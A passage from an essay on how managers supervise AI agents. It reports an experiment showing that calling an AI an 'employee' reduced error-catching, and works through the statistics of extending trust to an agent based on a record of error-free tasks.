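Calling the agent an employee may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly a third of managers in a Boston Consulting Group survey presented AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% listed agents on their organisation chart. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm tested the label's effect on more than 1,200 managers in human resources and finance, who all reviewed the same document containing several errors. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing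 and Review Behavior* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), lists three descriptions to compare: an AI tool, a human employee and an AI employee.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. The 18% is relative, so managers who would otherwise find 10 of 20 errors would find about 8 and miss about 12. Managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individual people and 8 points more to the AI.

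This is good evidence that a label alone can change how closely people check, because the document was the same in every group. But the experiment covered only a single review, and managers who had worked with an agent for months might rely less on the label and more on the agent's record. It also tested the label "employee", whereas Mollick's word is "intern", which suggests inexperience and could make people check more closely.

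Ferrazzi and Smith cite the experiment but still defend calling agents teammates, provided that companies set clear standards and say who is responsible. Those rules may help, but a manager can set them without calling the agent a teammate. She loses nothing by calling it software when she asks someone to check its work.

### Extending trust by degrees

If the manager extends trust by degrees, she needs to know how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that the agent reconciles 30 invoices and she finds no errors. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give only a 5% chance of 30 clean tasks in a row:

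(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.095, so she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tasks gives a quick estimate of this limit. She would need about 300 clean tasks to lower it to 1%. If the agent fails one of the first 30, the limit rises to about 15%, and she would need 46 tasks in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 10%.

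The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. If she catches only half of them, the limit after 30 apparently clean tasks is about 19%. She should therefore check the early tasks against the original documents.

It also assumes that future tasks come from the same mix as the 30. The agent might fail 1% of typed invoices and 40% of photographed receipts. If 95% of the work is typed, its overall failure rate is about 3%, and it has a 41% chance of completing 30 tasks without an error. If photographed receipts later make up half the work, the same agent's failure rate rises to 20.5%, twice the limit she correctly calculated for the old mix.

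The same arithmetic applies to a junior who completes 30 clean tasks, but the manager also knows what training he has had and which skills people usually learn first, so she can make a reasonable guess about the receipts. She can also expect him to be at least as good next month. But an agent's supplier may replace the model at any time, and a new model or harness needs to be tested on a new set of 30 tasks.

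People don't currently seem to extend trust to agents in this way. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while average differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation could come from individual developers matching independence to the task, or from noise in the ratings. Even so, an agent's independence seems to depend more on the developer supervising it than on the kind of work.

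A clean record is also just one reason to trust an agent with more. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more independence. Of the 175 responses, 66% mentioned reliable work and 59% asked for agents whose actions developers could see, limit or undo. One developer wanted it to be difficult for an agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

These safeguards matter because the same failure rate can be acceptable for one job and far too high for another. If reversing a wrong entry in the accounts costs the manager £20, a 10% failure rate costs an average of £2 per entry. If a wrong payment loses £5,000 that the firm can't recover, the same rate costs an average of £500 per payment. After thirty error-free invoices, she might stop checking each entry in advance but still approve every payment herself.
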